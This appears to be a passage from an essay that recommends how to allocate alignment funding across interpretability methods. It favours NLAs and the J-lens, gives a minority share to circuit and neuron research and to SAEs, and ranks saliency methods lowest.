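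NLAs and the J-lens have the best recent rate of progress, so they are good candidates to pursue. Outside testing would also be most valuable for these methods, because Anthropic built them and ran most of the tests. Fraser-Taliente's team has released its training code and several trained NLAs for open models, so other groups can do some of this testing without access to Claude.

Research on circuits and neurons deserves the minority share of funding. The neuron results of late 2026 look promising, but a few weeks is a very short time in which to measure a rate of progress, and similar studies have often looked promising at first. A funder could pay for the cheap tests that would distinguish between the rival accounts before funding anything large. SAEs deserve some support for generating hypotheses, but there is little reason to fund new designs whose main advantage is more accurate reconstruction.

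Saliency methods have the weakest claim on alignment funding, since engineers seem unlikely to learn more from any new attribution formula than from changing the input and observing the effect. The rules behind layerwise relevance propagation are still worth developing as part of other tools.
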